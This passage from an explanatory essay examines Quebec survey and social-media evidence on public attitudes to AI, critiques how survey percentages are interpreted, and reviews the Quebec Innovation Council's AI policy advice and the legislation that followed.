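| Rather or completely trust the government | 13% | 14% |
| At least moderate trust | 43% | 45% |

Together, the 87% and 13% figures exaggerate how united the public is in fear and distrust, because the first includes people who gave the middle answer and the second leaves them out. Including the middle answer in both gives 87% against about 44%, while excluding it from both gives about 59% against 13%. The government does poorly in either comparison, but a large group in the middle has some trust in it.

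The paper also reports that only 23% accept connected devices, whereas the Barometer found 65% in favour in 2018 and 70% in 2021. The 23% may include only those who are "very favourable" (21% in 2025). It is also close to the share who were opposed (27% in 2018 and 21% in 2021). Until it is clear what the 23% measures, it is a poor basis for claiming that Quebecers reject these devices.

If the 87% for privacy and cyberattacks comes from the Barometer's risk questions, it does not measure opinion about AI. Those questions are about data "on the internet or via connected objects" and attacks such as identity theft and viruses. AI can make these risks worse, but respondents were judging risks that existed long before AI. The figures on jobs and services are better evidence of what people thought of AI.

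### What 7.5 million posts add

Because survey respondents can only answer the questions they are asked, Kouloukoui and colleagues also analysed about 7.5 million posts on X, then called Twitter, from the same period. They used natural language processing, here meaning software that finds patterns such as recurring subjects in large amounts of text. Users brought up ethical concerns and the use of algorithms, which they perceived as a "threat cloud".

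The users raised ethics and algorithms without being prompted, which makes it less likely that the worries in the survey came only from its wording. But people who post about AI are a self-selected group, and a small number of very active accounts can produce much of the text. Collecting millions of posts doesn't make the users more representative of the population. The abstract also doesn't identify the users as Quebecers. Researchers can use the posts to decide what to ask in the next survey, but not to estimate how many Quebecers share a worry.

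### After ChatGPT

The 2025 questionnaire again covers AI, in a separate set of questions on education and work. Respondents state how familiar they are with generative AI, read a short definition, then rate their agreement with 11 statements. As in 2018, the statements distinguish between respondents' own jobs and other people's. They now also distinguish between general worry for oneself and for Quebec. Four statements describe benefits, such as saving time or creating jobs, so the list is reasonably balanced.

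Some statements are still worded so that they are easy to agree with, such as that generative AI "risks dehumanising certain services". Even an enthusiast could agree that this might happen to some service somewhere, and someone who had never thought about it may find it plausible on first reading. If the earlier surveys used similar wording, the 86% for dehumanisation shows that people recognise the danger, but not that they worry much about it. *What does the public think about AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, urges readers to be cautious with AI surveys in general, especially when basing strategy or decisions on them.

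Université Laval's *Une majorité d’internautes a de la difficulté à reconnaître l’intervention de l’intelligence* (2025) gives some idea of opinion since ChatGPT. It presents results from NETendances, the university's survey series on digital habits. A third of Quebec's adult internet users had tried a generative AI tool, including 58% of those aged 18 to 34 and 13% of those aged 55 and over. Only one in ten thought they had a good knowledge of AI, and 56% found it hard to tell whether an everyday technology relied on it.

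Among people who knew or used generative AI, 89% mentioned at least one fear. This is a high percentage, like those in Kouloukoui and colleagues' paper, but again a single mild worry was enough to count. Each specific fear was less common, with 51% mentioning fake news, 49% the erosion of critical thinking and 49% the security of personal data. The first two concern AI's effects on knowledge and judgement, which are absent from the headline results of 2018 and 2021. The fear of fake news is also consistent with the 2025 Barometer, in which only 43% felt confident that they could identify disinformation.

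CIRANO asked whether people trusted the government to manage a risk, while Université Laval asked users whether they trusted the tool. Users' trust depended on the task. 42% trusted the tool to summarise or write text, but only 20% trusted it for advice on everyday decisions. A single question about trust in "AI" would have missed this difference. Risk-based regulation relies on the same distinction when it treats a model's uses separately.

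## How do risk perception and communication enter advice on AI policy?

De Marcellis-Warin has brought public concerns into AI policy in two ways. She and Ingrid Peignier write the Barometer partly for decision-makers, and she has sat on several of the bodies that advise on AI in Quebec and abroad. Most of those bodies publish summaries of what many participants said, so their advice does not always reflect her own views.

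### How concern about a hazard grows or fades

Roger Kasperson and seven colleagues proposed the theory of the social amplification of risk in 1988 to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm, while others that experts consider serious attract little notice. People learn about most hazards from journalists, public agencies, campaign groups and friends. Each can make a hazard seem more or less serious by choosing what to repeat and how dramatically to tell it. People then avoid a product, sell their houses or demand new laws, and these reactions can cost more than the original accident. They also make news, which can cause further concern.

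Signals about a risk can also fade. A burning tanker closes a highway and leads the evening news, whereas a leak at a loading dock may be recorded only in the company's files. This may partly explain why the carriers in CIRANO's survey worried more about driving than about loading and unloading, though CIRANO's researchers did not test that explanation.

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier apply the theory in the 2025 Barometer, where they warn that people's perceptions are inseparable from the information around them at the time of the survey. The news that summer heavily covered subjects in the Barometer, including the SAAQclic inquiry and the housing crisis. On 28 August, the survey's last day, the government announced 600 new social and affordable homes.

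They add that generative AI has changed how information spreads. They draw on a report from the office of Quebec's chief scientist to describe tools that artificially extend the reach of movements and ideologies. These tools also produce fake images and cloned voices, and they make it harder to tell true from false when combined with social media algorithms. If they are right, AI could influence what people believe about every issue in the Barometer.

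In 2023, the Quebec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (Quebec Innovation Council) for advice on AI. In the council's file *Les autres impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle*, the leaders of its group on societal impacts explained that people tend to believe claims they have heard often, and that recommendation algorithms can reinforce this tendency. One person with a text generator can now imitate the many people once needed to repeat a rumour.

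De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier present the theory as background to their results, not as a finding. Their figures suggest that amplification is at least selective, since worry about the management of public projects rose after SAAQclic but worry about cyberattacks did not. Testing the theory properly would require data on what people had seen. The societal-impacts group recommended that Quebec make digital platforms share such data with designated researchers. De Marcellis-Warin has helped compile some of it. Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts* lists a 2025 dataset of tweets about AI and a 2026 dataset on public engagement with the World Health Organization on X. The second dataset ends in 2021, too early to show the effect of ChatGPT.

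### What officials can do with the answers

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier want decision-makers to take public concerns into account when they design and carry out a policy. However, the public may be badly informed, as the two researchers themselves stress. Many Quebecers doubt that they can identify disinformation, and barely a third said they had an adequate understanding of economic concepts. The researchers call this a major challenge for democracy.

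The answers can still help officials tell a misunderstanding from a grievance. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI system to rank emergency patients, and most people oppose it. If they believe the machine decides alone, when in fact a nurse checks every case, the hospital needs to explain the system better. But if they know the nurse has only ten seconds per patient, it needs to change the system. Officials can't distinguish these cases using a survey that records only "opposed", so someone has to ask people why they object.

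Specialists in risk communication came to this view gradually. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff wrote in 1995 that they first thought it was enough to get the numbers right and share them with the public. Later they tried to persuade people that the risk was worth taking, and eventually they concluded that they had to make the public partners.

Announcements of de Marcellis-Warin's talks on AI give their themes but not her arguments. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she joined a panel on AI and accessibility organised with UNESCO's Information for All Programme, according to CIRANO (2025). She also announced, with Anne-Marie Hubert, a project to help sustainable-finance investors anticipate the risks and opportunities of AI while "fostering a climate of trust for its adoption". In January 2026, she helped open a Montreal event on trustworthy AI with a talk about turning research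 into economic impact, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin takes part in the opening* (2026).

IVADO published advice for company boards on 3 December 2026, three months after de Marcellis-Warin took charge. IVADO's *Gouvernance de l’IA en entreprise* (2026) gives figures for the TSX 60, an index of large companies listed in Toronto. In 2026, 93% of these companies identified AI as an important risk, up from 75% a year earlier, and the share reporting direct oversight by the board rose from 58% to 87%. But few specified what they were doing about the risk. In terms of the risk-management cycle, most of these companies have identified a risk but not shown how they intend to treat it.

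IVADO recommends that directors learn more about AI, that companies modernise their risk management, and that governments give them clear policy directions. The advice, addressed to directors and public officials, summarises a panel discussion. The release quotes IVADO's training director, Réjean Roy, rather than de Marcellis-Warin. Its three headline recommendations do not include consulting employees or customers.

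### From the Montréal Declaration to the Innovation Council

De Marcellis-Warin contributed to the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI and helped create Obvia, an observatory on the effects of AI and digital technology on society. Her IVADO biography mentions both, along with her membership of Quebec's Commission on Ethics in Science and Technology, but does not describe her part in drafting the Declaration. Experts, interested organisations and citizens worked on the Declaration in 2017 and 2018. Its ten principles include prudence and democratic participation.

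The Innovation Council's exercise was much larger. CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed as member of an expert committee on AI* (2023) described it as a consultation to inform public policy. In the Council's final report, *Prêt pour l'IA*, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy (2024) count nearly 250 experts across six themes, more than 420 replies to a public questionnaire and about 1,500 people at a forum.

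De Marcellis-Warin and Éric Gingras, president of the union federation Centrale des syndicats du Québec, led the group on work and employment. Unions, employers' associations, professional bodies and researchers took part in its workshop at CIRANO on 26 June 2023. The notes, in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle sur le travail et l'emploi* (2024), record two main proposals.

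The first was to modernise labour law and review it continually. Participants wanted limits on employer surveillance, a right to work in French with AI interfaces, and continued access to a person when essential services go digital. They suggested defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is liable when a system fails. They agreed that workers, employers, unions and citizens should all help write the rules, though some warned that an overly rigid framework would discourage small firms from adopting AI.

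The second proposal was a national policy on continuing training, starting with AI lessons in primary school and lasting throughout working life. A register of AI skills would show which ones Quebec lacked. Participants did not want to leave this training to large technology companies, whose interests would influence it.

The experts disagreed widely about the size of the problem. One cited an International Labour Organization estimate that 5% of jobs were at risk, and another cited a figure of up to 96%, attributed to OpenAI. The notes do not define "at risk" for either figure, and the two studies may have measured different things. With estimates this far apart, continual review makes more sense than a single reform based on one forecast.

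Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, and Sophie Larivière-Mantha, president of Quebec's professional order of engineers, led another group that proposed to regulate AI by risk. In the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*, they recommended rules for the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, using a risk scale like the European Union's. De Marcellis-Warin is not on the group's list of participants.

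They made an exception for generative and high-capability systems, which might need their own rules. Such a system has no single use to classify, its errors pass into every application built on it, and it may develop abilities its designers did not foresee. If many people in finance relied on the same system, they might all act the same way at once and destabilise the economy. Hulin and Larivière-Mantha also reported the criticism that risk-based rules in general may lead regulators to accept serious harms, such as biased algorithms, as a normal trade-off for economic gains.

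The Council released its final report on 5 February 2024, according to Obvia (2024). Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy called for a framework law on AI, an independent authority to enforce it, and AI literacy in education from kindergarten to university. They also wanted the government to quickly begin revising labour law and social policy. This last recommendation matches the first proposal of de Marcellis-Warin's group and is the clearest sign of the group's work in the Council's formal advice.

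### What Quebec has done since

The Quebec labour ministry's *Portrait d’encadrements législatifs de l’intelligence artificielle en milieu de travail* (2026) reviews the laws that affect AI at work. The only Quebec law it lists is a privacy law that the province adopted in 2021, before the Council began its work. Under that law, businesses and public bodies must tell people when they use personal information to make a fully automated decision about them. The ministry does not claim that its list is exhaustive, but it is very unlikely to have missed a framework law on AI. The federal Bill C-27, which the governance group wanted Quebec's law to fit with, never passed.

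In autumn 2024, the ministry began consulting employers, unions and others on whether labour law still suited digital workplaces. By mid-2026, the consultation had produced a survey of other jurisdictions' rules, but the ministry listed no new Quebec law.

The Gouvernement du Québec has done more about its own use of AI. In June 2024 it issued principles for responsible use by public bodies, and the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2025) replaced the text of those principles in December 2025. The government has also set up a centre of expertise in AI and automation.

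The Council urged the government to make French-language works easier to find on streaming platforms, and Quebec has since adopted a law on the subject, which the Comité-conseil sur la découvrabilité des contenus culturels (2026) called an important step. In February 2026, the Assemblée nationale du Québec unanimously passed a motion recognising generative AI as a direct threat to people's work and economic stability. The motion, one of several on culture and education, creates no rights for workers.

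On 27 February 2026, Obvia launched a further study, which uses a UNESCO method to assess Quebec's readiness for AI. Obvia's *Faire le point sur l’intégration responsable de l’IA au Québec* (2026) describes more than 120 questions, mostly qualitative, on topics including work, education and culture. UNESCO planned to publish the final report in autumn 2026, with policy recommendations but no ranking. Roy represents IVADO on the steering committee, but de Marcellis-Warin is not a member.

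### Can public fear misdirect regulation?

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1999 that a frightening claim can gain credibility simply because people keep hearing it. Politicians then come under pressure to spend heavily on a small risk, and larger risks are neglected. Kuran and Sunstein wanted institutions that would partly shield regulators from this kind of public alarm.

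In a hypothetical example, a survey finds that 60% of people worry about scams that use cloned voices and 10% about errors in the software that calculates welfare benefits. A regulator with 70 inspectors follows the survey and assigns 60 to the scams and 10 to the errors. If the scams hurt 500 people a year and the errors hurt 5,000 just as badly, most of the inspectors are working on the less harmful problem.

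The best-known reply is a 1987 article by the psychologist Paul Slovic, which compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' judgements closely followed annual deaths. The public also considered whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, whether people could control it and whether they had chosen to face it. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts tend to leave out.

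The Council's work on employment supports Slovic here, because a count of accidents would miss much of what concerned participants. They described distribution centres where AI assigns tasks without fully accounting for the several kilometres a worker may already walk each day. They also feared that social workers would end up doing isolated tasks instead of looking after a person.

But Slovic's reply does not justify the way the inspectors were assigned, because people in that example hadn't heard about the benefit errors and were not applying different values. De Marcellis-Warin's criticism of the carriers shows that she does not assume perceptions are always right either. A regulator could use public concerns to decide which harms to count, then use the counts to decide where to send inspectors. This is an inference from the research, and de Marcellis-Warin has not proposed it as a rule.

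Too little public fear can also mislead a regulator. Many Quebecers have trouble recognising AI in everyday technology, and people can't object to a system they don't know is there. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggested giving everyone a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system.

Surveys can add to the amplification themselves, if ministers or journalists repeat the most alarming percentage without the question behind it.

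### Does acceptability research win consent for decisions already made?

A government that has already chosen a technology can use research on acceptability to learn which groups object and which message will calm them. Some of the Quebec material gives grounds for suspecting this use. The work group's participants had to suggest how Quebec could integrate AI responsibly into the labour market, which took the integration for granted. One expert told the group that nobody could oppose the deployment of AI in general. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy wrote that employers, unions and workers needed places to talk to ensure AI's social acceptability, which suggests that the talks were meant to secure acceptance.

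A related weakness of the Barometer is that it may be less likely to cover a subject that none of CIRANO's partners finds interesting. The partners, who include the energy companies Hydro-Québec and Énergir as well as Quebec's finance ministry, comment on the questionnaire as the researchers develop it and help identify new issues. The survey covers energy projects and public finances. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier take sole responsibility for the report, and a partner who suggests a question doesn't control the answers.

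The results are the best evidence against the suspicion. The Barometer has reported plenty of opposition to projects and low trust in the governments that help fund CIRANO's research. A researcher who only wanted to win consent would have little reason to publish such figures. A union president co-led the work group, which suggested prohibiting some uses of AI.

Publishing an objection doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, though, and its effect depends heavily on when officials consult the public. If they do so before choosing a system, an objection can still change the choice. Afterwards, they may have little left to adjust except the explanation. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier aim to use public concerns in the design of policy, which addresses this problem in principle, but only if officials consult people early and are prepared to drop a plan.

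When the Council released its report, the CSN, one of Quebec's large union federations, broadly welcomed the recommendations but wanted more than a survey. It asked for unions and workers to have a central role in developing a framework law and applying it in workplaces. More than two years later, the labour ministry still listed no such law.
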